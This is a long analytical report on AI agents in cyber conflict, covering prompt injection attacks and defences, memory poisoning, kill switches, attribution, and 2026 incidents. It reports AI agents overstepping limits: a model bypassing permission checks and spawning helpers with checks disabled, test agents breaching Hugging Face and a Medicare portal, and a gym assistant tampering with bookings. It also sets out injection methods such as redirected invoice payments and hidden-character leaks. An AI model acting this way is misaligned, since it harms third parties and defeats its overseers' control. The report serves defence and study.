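Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, studied what an agent might do when it suspects that a machine is a decoy. They treated each attack as a choice between continuing to attack a machine and skipping it to spend a limited budget elsewhere. In their tests, agents used their budget effectively when a decoy detector guided this choice.

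But defenders can also use an agent's avoidance of decoys to keep it away from real assets, as Tracebit's fake report did. Cox likewise mentions that agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes. OpenAI recommended decoys for a similar reason when it discussed the Hugging Face intrusion at the Black Hat security conference. Tracebit quotes it as saying that "uncertainty ultimately slows down an attacker".

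The fake report could backfire once attackers know about it, because an agent that recognised it as false would have a list of the real targets. Defenders would then have to vary their reports, perhaps by including some genuine decoys, so that the agent could learn nothing from them.

Horizon3.ai also found that bait cut human testers' interest in real weaknesses by 22% but did not reduce the models' interest. The company concludes that decoys are good for catching AI agents but bad for distracting them. This seems right for ordinary bait, which gives an agent another target. It is too pessimistic about the methods in Mantis and the October study, which give the agent a reason to leave the real target alone or keep it occupied elsewhere.

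### Attackers without safeguards

In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected that the July study's method works only on agents with guardrails, and that more attackers will use models without guardrails as locally run AI becomes common. Tracebit has no data to answer this objection. Schneier is very probably right about text that works by provoking a refusal.

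One reader who replied to his post suggested that models without guardrails might be even easier to subvert, and that a defender could get them to reveal secrets. Another argued that a language model treats everything in its input alike, so anyone who can add to that input can change what the model does. A third expected the method to be short-lived, because attackers would see in their logs that something had stopped and add a filter.

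The experiments give the first reply some support. Pasquini and colleagues had trouble getting models to run openly malicious commands because of the models' safety training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet avoided the commands in CHeaT's traps 44% of the time, apparently for the same reason. A model without safety training would lack this protection, so the attacker's own computer might be at greater risk, though nobody seems to have tested this.

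The October traps are a better answer to Schneier because they worked without any refusals. An agent without safety training can still waste an hour on encrypted files or be misled by a false report. Whether a model with its safeguards removed would be as easy to fool as Kimi or Qwen is also untested, but there is no obvious reason why it would be harder.

Filtering is a serious threat to any trap that uses fixed text. Tracebit has published its trigger texts, so an attacker could block those exact strings without rejecting much else. General filters are harder to build. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues trained one that reduced the success of their traps to 5%, but it also rejected 66% of harmless material.

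Published traps may also end up in the training data for new models. Tracebit expects this to happen to its own research soon. Defenders could keep their best traps secret, but then outsiders could not check whether they work. A more practical approach is to publish the general method and keep changing the details, which Tracebit offers to do for its customers.

### From stalling an agent to striking its host

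These techniques differ greatly in how far the defender reaches.

| Technique | Effect | Where the defender acts |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy with an alarm | Detection only | Own network |
| Text that makes the model refuse | Disabling | Own network, though the model that reads it may run elsewhere |
| False report or log entry | Disabling or diversion | As above |
| Endless folders or slow services | Diversion | As above |
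| Isolated shadow system | Diversion | Own network |
| Program run on the attacker's machine | Takeover | A computer outside the defender's network |

Most of these defences leave the defender in control only of its own files and services. The agent stops or continues with something useless, and the attacker's computer is unharmed. Mantis's endless folders are a borderline case. The agent enters them on the defender's instructions, so the defender has briefly taken it over. But the agent follows those instructions because they seem to serve its original goal, and it would probably not follow any that plainly did not.

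Attacking the agent's host computer is a real takeover. In the Mantis tests, the defender gained working remote access to that computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues got all three of the hacking tools they tested to run untrusted code without prompt injection. BlackSea, a system described in *Say Shibboleth*, similarly leaves booby-trapped files on a decoy machine for the attacker to take and open.

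These are also the clearest cases of hack-back. Pasquini and colleagues kept all their experiments in isolated environments and acknowledged the legal and ethical problems. In practice, a careful attacker will run the agent in a sandbox, as the intruder at Hugging Face did, and a defender who captures the sandbox may gain very little before it disappears. The computer running the agent could also belong to another victim.

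Even stalling can affect third parties. Criminals sometimes run AI models on stolen accounts, in which case a trap designed to increase the attacker's bill would increase the account owner's bill instead. A defender who only wants more time does not need to maximise that cost.

One of Tracebit's nine techniques is to try to persuade the agent to disclose what access it has and what it intends to do. This goes further than stalling the agent but stops short of striking back. It could give a defender some of the intelligence they might otherwise seek through a takeover, without accessing the attacker's computer.

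For most companies, stalling the agent and cutting off its access is the better choice. Both steps are needed because a stalled agent still holds any credentials it has stolen, and its operator can give them to another copy. *Optional Traps* tests a system in which the decoy's alarm directly cuts off the intruder's access, and measures whether this disrupts a legitimate user of the same service. The company can do all of this on its own systems, and the principle is the same whichever model the attacker uses.

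## Building AI agents that cannot be commandeered

An outsider can commandeer an AI agent, or a drone with an unprotected radio link, because neither checks who is giving the orders. A drone's maker can fix this with authentication. Authentication does less for an AI agent, which has to read emails and web pages from strangers to do its job and may obey instructions it finds in them. Its builder therefore has to check who may give the agent orders and also limit what outside text can make it do. The methods that work best so far also stop the agent from doing some of the work people want from it.

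### Why a model confuses data with orders

A language model receives its combined input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Developers can put markers around a document to show that it is only data, but the markers are also tokens, and nothing forces the model to follow them. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "instruction boundary collapse" and counts it among six basic weaknesses of AI agents.

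Older software had a similar problem. Websites often pass what a visitor types to a database, and attackers found that if they typed database commands into a form, the database would run them. This attack, called SQL injection, has a complete fix. The website sends the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

Language models may never get such a fix. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that training a model or marking its data only imposes a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none. The post warns builders about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

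This is a judgement about current models, not a proof. Someone may build a model that takes in instructions and data through separate channels, but a company deploying an agent in 2026 has to plan for the models available.

### Training and filtering

The simplest defences change only the text around outside data. Spotlighting puts markers around the data and adds an instruction that the model must never follow instructions between them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the data, so the request is the last thing the model reads. A more thorough defence is to train the model on many documents with planted instructions until it ignores those instructions.

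Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated settings, such as a bank and an office chat service, where an agent carries out ordinary tasks while reading material that contains planted attacks. As few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% succeeded against MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model.

A filter inspects the data before the agent reads it. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second, ordinary language model to check each piece of incoming data for injected instructions. If the second model finds one, it copies out the offending passage, a simple program deletes that passage from the data, and the agent receives the rest. The agent can then finish its task, which it could not do if the filter discarded the whole document.

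With GPT-4.1 as the filter, PromptArmor missed 0.13% of the contaminated items and wrongly flagged 0.56% of the clean ones. The attack success rate fell from 54.5% to zero. Under attack, the agent also completed 72% of its users' tasks, up from 64%, because the attacks no longer distracted it. The agent that was hijacked so often without the filter also ran on GPT-4.1, so it seems that a model can often recognise an injection that it would have obeyed in the middle of another task. GPT-3.5 was a much weaker filter, missing 16% of the contaminated items and wrongly flagging 11% of the clean ones.

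### What happened when the attackers adapted

All those results come from attacks written in advance, but a real attacker can keep changing the wording until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences this way. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly wrote a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. The team also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

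More than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the 12 defences, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker, who saw only whether each attempt worked and had six rounds to improve the attack.

| Defence | Method | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks | Tested by |
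|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers around outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard | Filter that deletes suspicious sentences | 0% | 28% | Ma and colleagues |
| DataFilter | Filter that rewrites the data | 12.6% | 33.4% | Ma and colleagues |
| DRIFT | Planned actions, with a model checking for conflicts | 2.6% | 6.4% | Ma and colleagues |

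The figures from Ma and colleagues are for agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model. The two teams' results are hard to compare. Nasr and colleagues reached a 71% success rate against PIGuard, but they used a different model, more computing power and an attacker who could see the filter's confidence scores. Access to those scores may explain little of the gap. When Ma and colleagues gave their own attacker similar information, its success rate fell from 28% to 23%, because it began to write texts that passed the filter but no longer persuaded the agent.

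Some defences depend on attackers not knowing how they work. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises an alarm if both runs try to take the same action. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only about 3% of fixed attacks got past it. Nasr and colleagues got 76% of their attacks past it without using any knowledge of how it worked, and 95% once their attacker knew the design.

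People were still better attackers than programs. On a selection of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human competitors together succeeded in all of them.

These tests show that a determined attacker can break a defence, but they don't measure how much effort that takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers generous resources, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. Neither team tested PromptArmor. Shi and colleagues report that it also withstands adaptive attacks, but other designers had tested their own defences too. The most similar defence in the table is DataFilter, which also uses a language model to remove injected instructions, and adaptive attacks nearly tripled its failure rate. PromptArmor's near-zero figure will probably rise when other teams attack it.

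One case from AutoDojo shows why filters have such trouble. A user asks a banking agent to pay a bill that an attacker has tampered with. In the fixed attack, the bill contains an obvious message to the AI, which PIGuard deletes. In the adaptive version, the bill gives the attacker's account as the new payment destination. PIGuard looks for instructions and nothing in the bill reads as one, so it passes the bill on unchanged and the agent pays. This is ordinary invoice fraud, which also works on human clerks.

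How much the user leaves open also matters. Ma and colleagues divided users' requests into three groups. Some specify everything, such as changing an address to the one given. Others name the action but leave details to a document, as with the bill. In the loosest, the user tells the agent to do whatever a document says, such as everything on a to-do list. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43%, 64% and 88% of the time respectively. The last figure rests on only four different requests, but the trend is plausible because an agent told to do everything on a list has no way of telling that one item came from an attacker.

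### The newest models

Newer models resist injection much better than the models in most of these studies. Even with no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. In a June 2026 system card (a developer's report on a model's tests), Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test by the outside security company Gray Swan. According to the consultancy Digital Applied's (2026) reading of the card, adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Mythos 5 and 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released newer versions, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next card, reports further improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists prompt injection among the subjects of the November card.

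TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, injections typed directly into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6. They succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, which is the route that matters for an agent.

Whether 0.41% is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. The coding test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the success rate of a single attempt and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 is:

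1 − (1 − 0.0041)²⁰⁰ ≈ 56%

The real chance is probably lower, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios. But sending 200 emails costs an attacker almost nothing. Simon Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", argues that a defence which works 99% of the time is not good enough, just as databases would be unsafe if the fix for SQL injection worked only 99% of the time. His argument is convincing for an agent that can send money or confidential files, but an occasional failure may be tolerable in one that only summarises web pages for its user.

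Adding a filter to a strong model can do more harm than good. DeepSeek-v4-Pro resisted over 90% of fixed attacks on its own. The PIGuard filter stopped the rest, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4% because it deleted harmless sentences that the agent needed. Adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

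A builder can instead assume that an injection will sometimes fool the model, and design the system so that this does little harm. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

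In the strictest design, the model only translates a request into one of a few fixed actions and never receives the results. A shop's chatbot might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password settings. Outside text cannot mislead this agent because it never receives any, but the agent can do little more than a menu could.

Another design makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads outside text. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, the agent plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can still change the email's contents.

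When a job involves many documents, the system can give each one to a separate copy of the model that may return only a fixed kind of answer. If the task is to find this month's invoices, each copy answers yes or no. A malicious file can make the copy reading it wrongly answer yes, but it cannot affect how the agent treats any other file.

The "dual LLM" design, which Willison proposed in 2023, keeps untrusted text away from the model that takes the user's orders and controls the tools, so instructions hidden in the text never reach it. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text. When it finds, say, an email address, ordinary software stores the address under a label, which the first model can use without receiving the address.

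CaMeL, a system from Google and ETH Zurich, develops this idea further. The first model turns the user's request into a short computer program before the system reads any outside data. As the program runs, the system records where each piece of information came from. Before every tool call, it checks those records against security rules, which might forbid sending a confidential document to an address that came from a stranger's email. The check is ordinary software, so clever wording cannot change its result. The remaining design removes the user's text once the system has extracted the request, in case that text also contains an injection.

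CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in tests by Ma and colleagues, but on four of the five models it also reduced the agent's ability to do ordinary work the most. It needs security rules written for each setting. An earlier study using AgentDyn, a second and more open-ended benchmark, found that no attacks succeeded against agents protected by CaMeL, but those agents completed none of the users' tasks.

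Two other systems seemed to interfere less with an agent's work when tested on AgentDojo. Progent lists the tool calls a task may use, and ROPE blocks a sensitive action if a key detail came from an outsider. Each lowered the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. On AgentDyn, however, both tested models finished fewer than 7% of their tasks with Progent, compared with 47% and 37% without it. Agents using ROPE kept most of their usefulness on both benchmarks and still resisted attacks, but ROPE and AutoDojo have the same first author, so an independent test would be valuable.

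Fixing the plan in advance also fails against some attacks. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that attackers have planted text that stays inactive in the conversation until a later message from the user. By then the agent is making a new plan, and it reads the planted text as it does so.

### Who may give the agent orders

Even an agent that ignored every stranger's email would still have to identify its owner. A message that claims to come from the head of IT is no evidence that it does, because anyone can type it. Models still accept such claims too readily. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 otherwise does well in tests of its behaviour, but is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation that it cannot verify.

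The fix is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide what a person may do. The person signs in, and the software attaches their verified identity and a list of their permissions to each request. The model can't change either. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply this to a customer service chatbot, which a customer might otherwise trick into returning somebody else's order. The chatbot can ask the customer to sign in before it acts, or the system can block access to other customers' data for the whole session.

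Verifying who sent a command protects an AI agent less than it protects a drone. A drone command such as "land" has a fixed meaning, but the sender of a message to an AI agent may have pasted in a document containing someone else's instructions. A signature proves only which account sent the message, so the system also has to track where each piece of text in it came from.

David C recommends a simple rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An agent reading an email from a stranger could then do only what the company would let that stranger do, which is almost nothing. The rule is hard to follow in practice because people often want an agent so that it can read a stranger's email and then do something useful inside the company.

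Permissions should also be narrow and short-lived. An agent that books meetings needs access to the calendar but not the payroll system. If its access key stops working when the task ends, a thief who copies the key gains little. The intruder at Hugging Face spread by collecting credentials, and it would not have got as far if each key had opened only one system. Expiry alone is a weak defence against an attacking AI agent, because a key might last an hour and the agent may need only minutes.

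The system can ask a person to confirm serious actions, such as making payments or deleting files. But people who face a stream of requests begin to approve them without reading, and many users cannot judge whether a technical command is safe. Confirmation is also much harder on a smartwatch or by voice than on a full screen. For a payment, the screen should show the actual recipient and amount, taken directly from the pending action. It should not rely on the agent's summary, because an attacker who has taken over the agent could falsify it.

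All these checks must run where the agent cannot reach them. Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, and in fewer than 0.01% of cases it started helper agents with the checks switched off. No attacker was involved, but an agent that gets past permission checks to finish its work may also do so for an attacker.

### Memory that keeps an attack alive

An ordinary prompt injection stops working when the conversation ends, but many agents now keep notes between conversations, and an injection that gets into the notes can take effect again weeks later. *Zombie Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company's support agent that looks up a fix on the web and saves a short note of what worked. The page contains hidden instructions, and some end up in the note. Days later a different employee reports a different problem, the agent consults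 its notes, and the hidden instructions lead it to send details of the new case to an outsider.

The researchers tested two common kinds of memory, using agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7 Flash. The first kind keeps only the most recent text, so an injection should eventually drop out. The researchers' injection made the agent fetch it again before each task, and it was still there after 20 unrelated tasks. The second kind stores thousands of notes and looks up the most relevant ones. The agent ended up with about 240 copies of the planted text in a database of 3,000 notes, and when it looked up 50 notes, about 23 were malicious.

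The second test favoured the attacker, because the agent first completed 300 tasks that lured it to the malicious site. A single visit would presumably leave far fewer copies. The attack worked in about 77% of later tasks when the agent saved the raw text in its notes, but in only 3% to 15% when it saved just its own reflections or lessons. Summarising is therefore a useful precaution, but an agent that handles hundreds of tasks a day would still misbehave often.

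An agent that keeps returning to an attacker's page resembles a computer in a botnet, because the attacker can give it new orders by changing the page. Brodt and colleagues list lasting infection and remote command among the seven stages of such attacks. Attacks that go well beyond a single misleading reply are no longer rare. Of the 36 incidents and research demonstrations the paper covers, at least 21 went through four or more stages according to its abstract, or at least 15 according to its introduction.

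Memory needs the same treatment as incoming email. If each note is labelled with its source, text from a website stays untrusted when the agent reads it again. Keeping each user's notes separate would have protected the second employee in the example. After an attack, the owner must clean the notes as well as restart the agent, or the injection will come back, much as PlugX could return from an old USB stick.

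### A malicious email, layer by layer

Suppose a sales manager asks her AI agent to reply to a supplier's email, using her recent messages to find the information the supplier requested. An attacker has hidden text in the email that tells the agent to find a confidential price list and send it to an outside address. Each defence stops a different part of this attack.

| Layer | What it stops | What can still get through |
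|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Most crude attempts | Wording that the attacker has refined against this model |
| Filter | Text that reads like an instruction | Text that reads like ordinary business |
| Plan made before reading | Extra steps, such as forwarding or deleting emails | A changed search, or changed wording in the reply |
| Separate reader without tools | The hidden text reaching the model that controls the tools | A draft reply that the attacker has shaped |
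| Check on where data comes from and goes | Confidential material in a message to an outsider | Whatever the company's rules wrongly allow |
| Narrow permissions | Access to the price list, if the task does not need it | Leaks from messages that the task does need |
| Confirmation by the manager | A strange recipient or an obvious leak | Data hidden in invisible characters |
| Protected memory | The same attack returning next week | Anything the agent has already sent |

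The attack is harder to stop if the supplier is the attacker. A plan made in advance then gives much less protection, because the manager asked for a reply to that address. The hidden text only has to get the price list into the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the list could be written in characters that do not appear on the screen, and then even a careful manager would approve the message.

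The simplest protection is probably the best in this case: letting the agent search only the manager's correspondence with that supplier, so that it has no price list to leak. This is less convenient for her, because the answer may be in a message from a colleague, which she would have to add herself.

Emails that stay inside the company need the checks too. An attacker may want the agent to email a colleague and ask them to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and a message from the manager's own account would look genuine.

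Layered defences stop fewer attacks than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. If the model follows 1% of injections and the filter misses 10%, one in a thousand should get through both, but only if the two fail independently. Text that reads like ordinary business may get past both. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. Adding a fixed plan or a narrow permission to a filter helps more than adding a second filter, because an injection's wording can't change the plan or the permission.

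The company should also keep records of what the agent reads and does. David C notes that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls can reveal it early. The adaptive attacks in both studies relied on repeated attempts. An attacker might not get enough tries if the company investigates the first few failures.

### A stop order that works

An agent must ignore strangers' orders but still stop when its owner tells it to. These requirements conflict if the stop order is a message the agent reads. If the agent obeys every message telling it to stop, anyone who can email it can switch it off, but if it doubts such messages, it may carry on when its owner needs it to stop. Training it to resist people who imitate its owner could make this second problem worse.

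The owner can avoid the conflict by stopping the agent without asking it to stop. An agent acts only through its tools, so a switch in the software between the model and those tools can block every further action. The owner can cancel the agent's access keys at the same time. The model may go on producing text, but the text has no effect. This works even if someone has taken over the agent, because its agreement is not needed.

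The switch has to cover everything the agent has started. An agent may have launched helpers, scheduled a job for midnight or obtained keys to other services, and stopping the original program leaves all of these active. The agent must also be unable to change the switch, because an agent working to finish a task has a reason to avoid being stopped. Mythos 5.1's behaviour around broken permission checks is only indirect evidence of this danger, as those were not stop orders, but it is reason enough to keep the switch out of the agent's control.

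A stop order is also useless if it cannot reach the agent. In the Naval Postgraduate School's tests, the operator lost contact with the drone hijacking device while it was attacking. With short-lived keys, the agent can be stopped without receiving a message. If the owner's system has to renew the agent's access every five minutes, the agent loses its tools soon after contact breaks. However, a network fault or an attacker who can block the renewals will also stop the agent.

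Stopping is usually acceptable for an office agent, but not for a drone in flight, because cutting the motors would drop it on whatever is below. Stopping an AI agent halfway through moving a customer database can also do harm. The builder has to decide in advance how the agent should stop during each kind of task. A drone might land at the nearest clear spot, while a database agent might undo the unfinished step and then halt.

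Companies could reasonably let more people stop an agent than direct it, because a mistaken stop normally just delays work, while a mistaken order can send money to a thief. A company might let any employee halt an agent that is behaving strangely, but let only the agent's owner restart it. Employees would still have to sign in first, so that outsiders couldn't halt the company's agents.

### The same protection for hostile agents

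Anything that makes AI agents harder to commandeer can also protect an attacker's agent from its target. Criminals use the same models as everyone else, so they benefit when a developer trains a model to ignore injected text. Mantis relies on such text to misdirect intruders. Help Net Security reports that Tracebit's refusal traps likewise exploit a flaw that most security researchers think nobody can fully prevent. If developers do find a way to prevent it, these traps will stop working. Research on commandeering agents and research on hardening them also contribute to each other. Xu and colleagues describe a cycle in which data from real attacks and defences helps to train more robust agents.

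The strongest protections are much less useful to an attacker, though. An office agent can often plan its work before reading anything, because its user knows what the task involves. A hacking agent has to choose each step based on what it found in the last one, like the agent with orders to do whatever is on the to-do list. Fixing its plan in advance would cripple it, and so would barring outside text from ever influencing its actions.

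An attacker could borrow part of the dual LLM design. One model would read what the target's computers return and pass only simple facts, such as a software version, to the model that chooses the next step. This would block a planted instruction to run a program on the agent's own machine, but not false information, because a false version number looks the same as a true one. Traps built on false information, like most of those in CHeaT, should still work against such an agent.

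Authentication is simpler for an attacker to adopt. Just as an authenticated radio link protects a hostile drone, signing every order to an agent prevents a defender from impersonating the attacker, even to tell the agent to stop. If the agent runs on a commercial AI service, the provider can still cut it off, but nobody can cut off a model the attacker has downloaded.

The defensive value of hijacking hostile agents is not a good reason to leave AI agents vulnerable to hijacking. A weakness that lets a company misdirect an intruding agent also lets strangers misdirect the company's own agents, which hold its passwords and constantly read outside text. The company can also cut off an intruding agent's access, which does not require the agent to obey.

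## Knowing whose machine it is

A defender can often tell which computer an attack comes from, but that seldom reveals who is behind it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website. If either victim had struck back during the attack, it would have had to guess whose agents they were. Both victims learned who had been running the agents only when the operator came forward, which took a week in Hugging Face's case and almost twelve weeks in Australia's.

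### Machine, operator and responsible party

Attribution means identifying the machine, its operator and the responsible party, and a defender may know one without the others. If a drone flies over a stadium, a radio receiver may pick up its serial number and the pilot's position, which identify the machine and its operator. The responsible party could still be someone else, such as a broadcaster that hired the pilot.

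With an AI agent, the gap can be much wider, because the person who set the task may have asked for something different from what the agent does. Even if defenders know which model an agent runs on, they learn little about its operator. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the use of a Chinese one in an attack is not evidence that the attacker is Chinese. Hugging Face's investigators used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the break-in.

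How much a defender needs to know depends on what it plans to do. To block a machine, the defender only has to recognise it. Before taking the machine over, the defender should know who owns it, because the owner may be another victim. Retaliation requires the most evidence, since it makes sense only against the party responsible.

### Borrowed machines and false flags

Many attackers work through other people's computers, as with the botnets described earlier. A defender who correctly traces such an attack arrives at a computer whose owner doesn't know it is infected. In a false flag operation, the attacker also plants evidence that points to a particular third party.

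The best-known false flag in computer security is Olympic Destroyer, malware that struck the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony on 9 February 2018. It cut off Wi-Fi, took down the official website and stopped some spectators from printing their tickets. Some researchers soon found code that resembled the work of North Korean hackers, while others saw similarities with Chinese groups.

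Microsoft's programming tools leave a small record inside a finished program, listing the tools that built it. The strongest clue pointing to North Korea was that this record, in one part of Olympic Destroyer, exactly matched one from North Korean malware. In March 2018 the security company Kaspersky showed that the record was forged. It listed an old version of the tools, but the program contained text that only a much newer version would have added. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Olympic Destroyer attack and others.

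Kaspersky could expose the forgery because the forger had made a mistake. A more careful forger might have gone unnoticed, leaving an apparently exact technical match as the best evidence against the wrong country. Even with the mistake, it took a month to clear up the false clue and more than two and a half years to bring charges, while a defender who wants to strike back during an attack has hours.

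### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agent that broke into Hugging Face was active from 9 to 13 July 2026. When the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. It thought the agent's model might be either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight one without restrictions.

Neither was right. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work for the test, and they had searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers.

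In hindsight, some of the clues pointed to a test. Hugging Face had noticed that the attacking software seemed to be built on tools for security research. According to its later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently connected to hacking benchmarks. But a defender asking who would want those files would have been unlikely to suspect one of the world's best-known AI companies first.

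Other clues were ambiguous. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini (*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, 2026) that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result. This could be a sign of restraint, or of a professional thief trying to avoid attention.

OpenAI did not know that it was the attacker either. According to its technical report on the incident, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials.

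Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face also recognised the name of an OpenAI server and the storage account the agents had used. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

Each of these matches was weak on its own. The server name could have meant that OpenAI was another victim, and the owners of some of the credentials had exposed them on the internet, where an outsider could have found them. Together with OpenAI's records of what its agents had done, the matches were convincing, but Hugging Face needed the operator's help to reach that conclusion. Even with that help, The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that the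 two companies' first public accounts described materially different routes of attack.

### Whom a counterstrike would have hit

Hugging Face is not known to have attacked anyone in return, so what follows is reasoning from the published facts.

The obvious target would have been the computer sending the commands. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) reports that this was a sandbox that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI's report identifies it as an application for CyberGym, a hacking benchmark. A strike on it would have hit a customer who had been careless but had no part in the attack.

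The strike might also have harmed Modal, whose own platform the agents had not breached. Forlini reports that Hugging Face had to amend its timeline to make this clear. If a victim can give the wrong impression of a company's role two weeks after an attack, it could easily make a worse mistake during the attack.

Wiping the sandbox would have destroyed evidence as well. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions from logs it retrieved from the sandbox during what it calls its "counter-intervention". Retrieving them would itself count as a form of hack-back if neither the sandbox's owner nor Modal had agreed to it. Hugging Face seems to have had these logs when it made its disclosure, but even they did not show who the operator was.

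Other possible targets were the accounts the agents had used. OpenAI counted four besides those at Hugging Face, each at a different service and all belonging to other people. The agents relayed traffic through one, stored data in another and only read from the remaining two. If Hugging Face had wiped the storage account, OpenAI would not have found the stolen credentials there, and the two companies might have taken much longer to connect their investigations.

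A defender could also have planted text for the agent to read, which would have reached the models inside OpenAI. Text that only made them stop would probably have been the least harmful counterstrike available. An instruction to run a program would have been riskier, because the program might have run in the Modal customer's sandbox or on OpenAI's research systems, where the agents had already gained far more access than OpenAI intended.

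Even if Hugging Face had guessed the operator correctly, a counterattack would have targeted one of its own customers, which did not know what its agents were doing and cooperated as soon as it found out. Telephoning that customer would have achieved more. Hugging Face shut the intruder out and replaced the stolen credentials, and it could do both without knowing who the operator was.

Responsibility for the attack is still partly unsettled. OpenAI accepts that its models carried it out, and Hugging Face's chief executive says he strongly believes there was no malicious intent. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its creator's control. He thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis. The technical evidence in Hugging Face's logs would have been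 just as thin in that case.

### The Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

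OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from another Australian health agency and failed. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs, but did not notify Services Australia until 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff found the message the following afternoon.

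Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach four days later. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, calling the situation "unacceptable" and criticising both the delay and the way OpenAI had given notice (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

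The published timeline does not indicate that Services Australia noticed the intrusion in June. If its analysts had noticed, they would have seen an unknown visitor try one health agency and then break into another before dawn. That would have looked like an attempt to steal medical records, with nothing to suggest a research assistant gathering figures on public spending. The agency was entitled to stop the break-in, but its analysts would probably have misjudged the motive.

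### Harmless agents that look like attackers

Some agents alarm a defender without breaking into anything. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed an AI assistant whose user had wanted to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. The gym's logs would have shown someone tampering with its records, but the user had not approved the tampering.

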